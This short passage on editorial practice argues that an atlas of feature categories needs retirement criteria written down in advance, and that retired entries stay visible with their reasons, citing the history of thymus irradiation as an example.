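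When the editors create a category, they should write down what would make them retire it, before anyone's reputation depends on it. One possible condition is that, in two consecutive yearly reviews, readers who know the category's definition can't predict which new texts will activate its features any better than readers who have the definition of a neighbouring category. The editors would then merge the two categories. Another condition is that most of the category's reference features fail the seed test and no stable group replaces them.

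A retired category should stay in the atlas, marked as retired, with the reason and a link to whatever replaced it. If the editors delete it, people who learned it earlier will keep using it and newcomers won't know why they shouldn't. The editors also have to reach the people who act on the category. The British inquiry into the thymus had published its findings by 1931, but doctors were still irradiating healthy babies nearly twenty years later.
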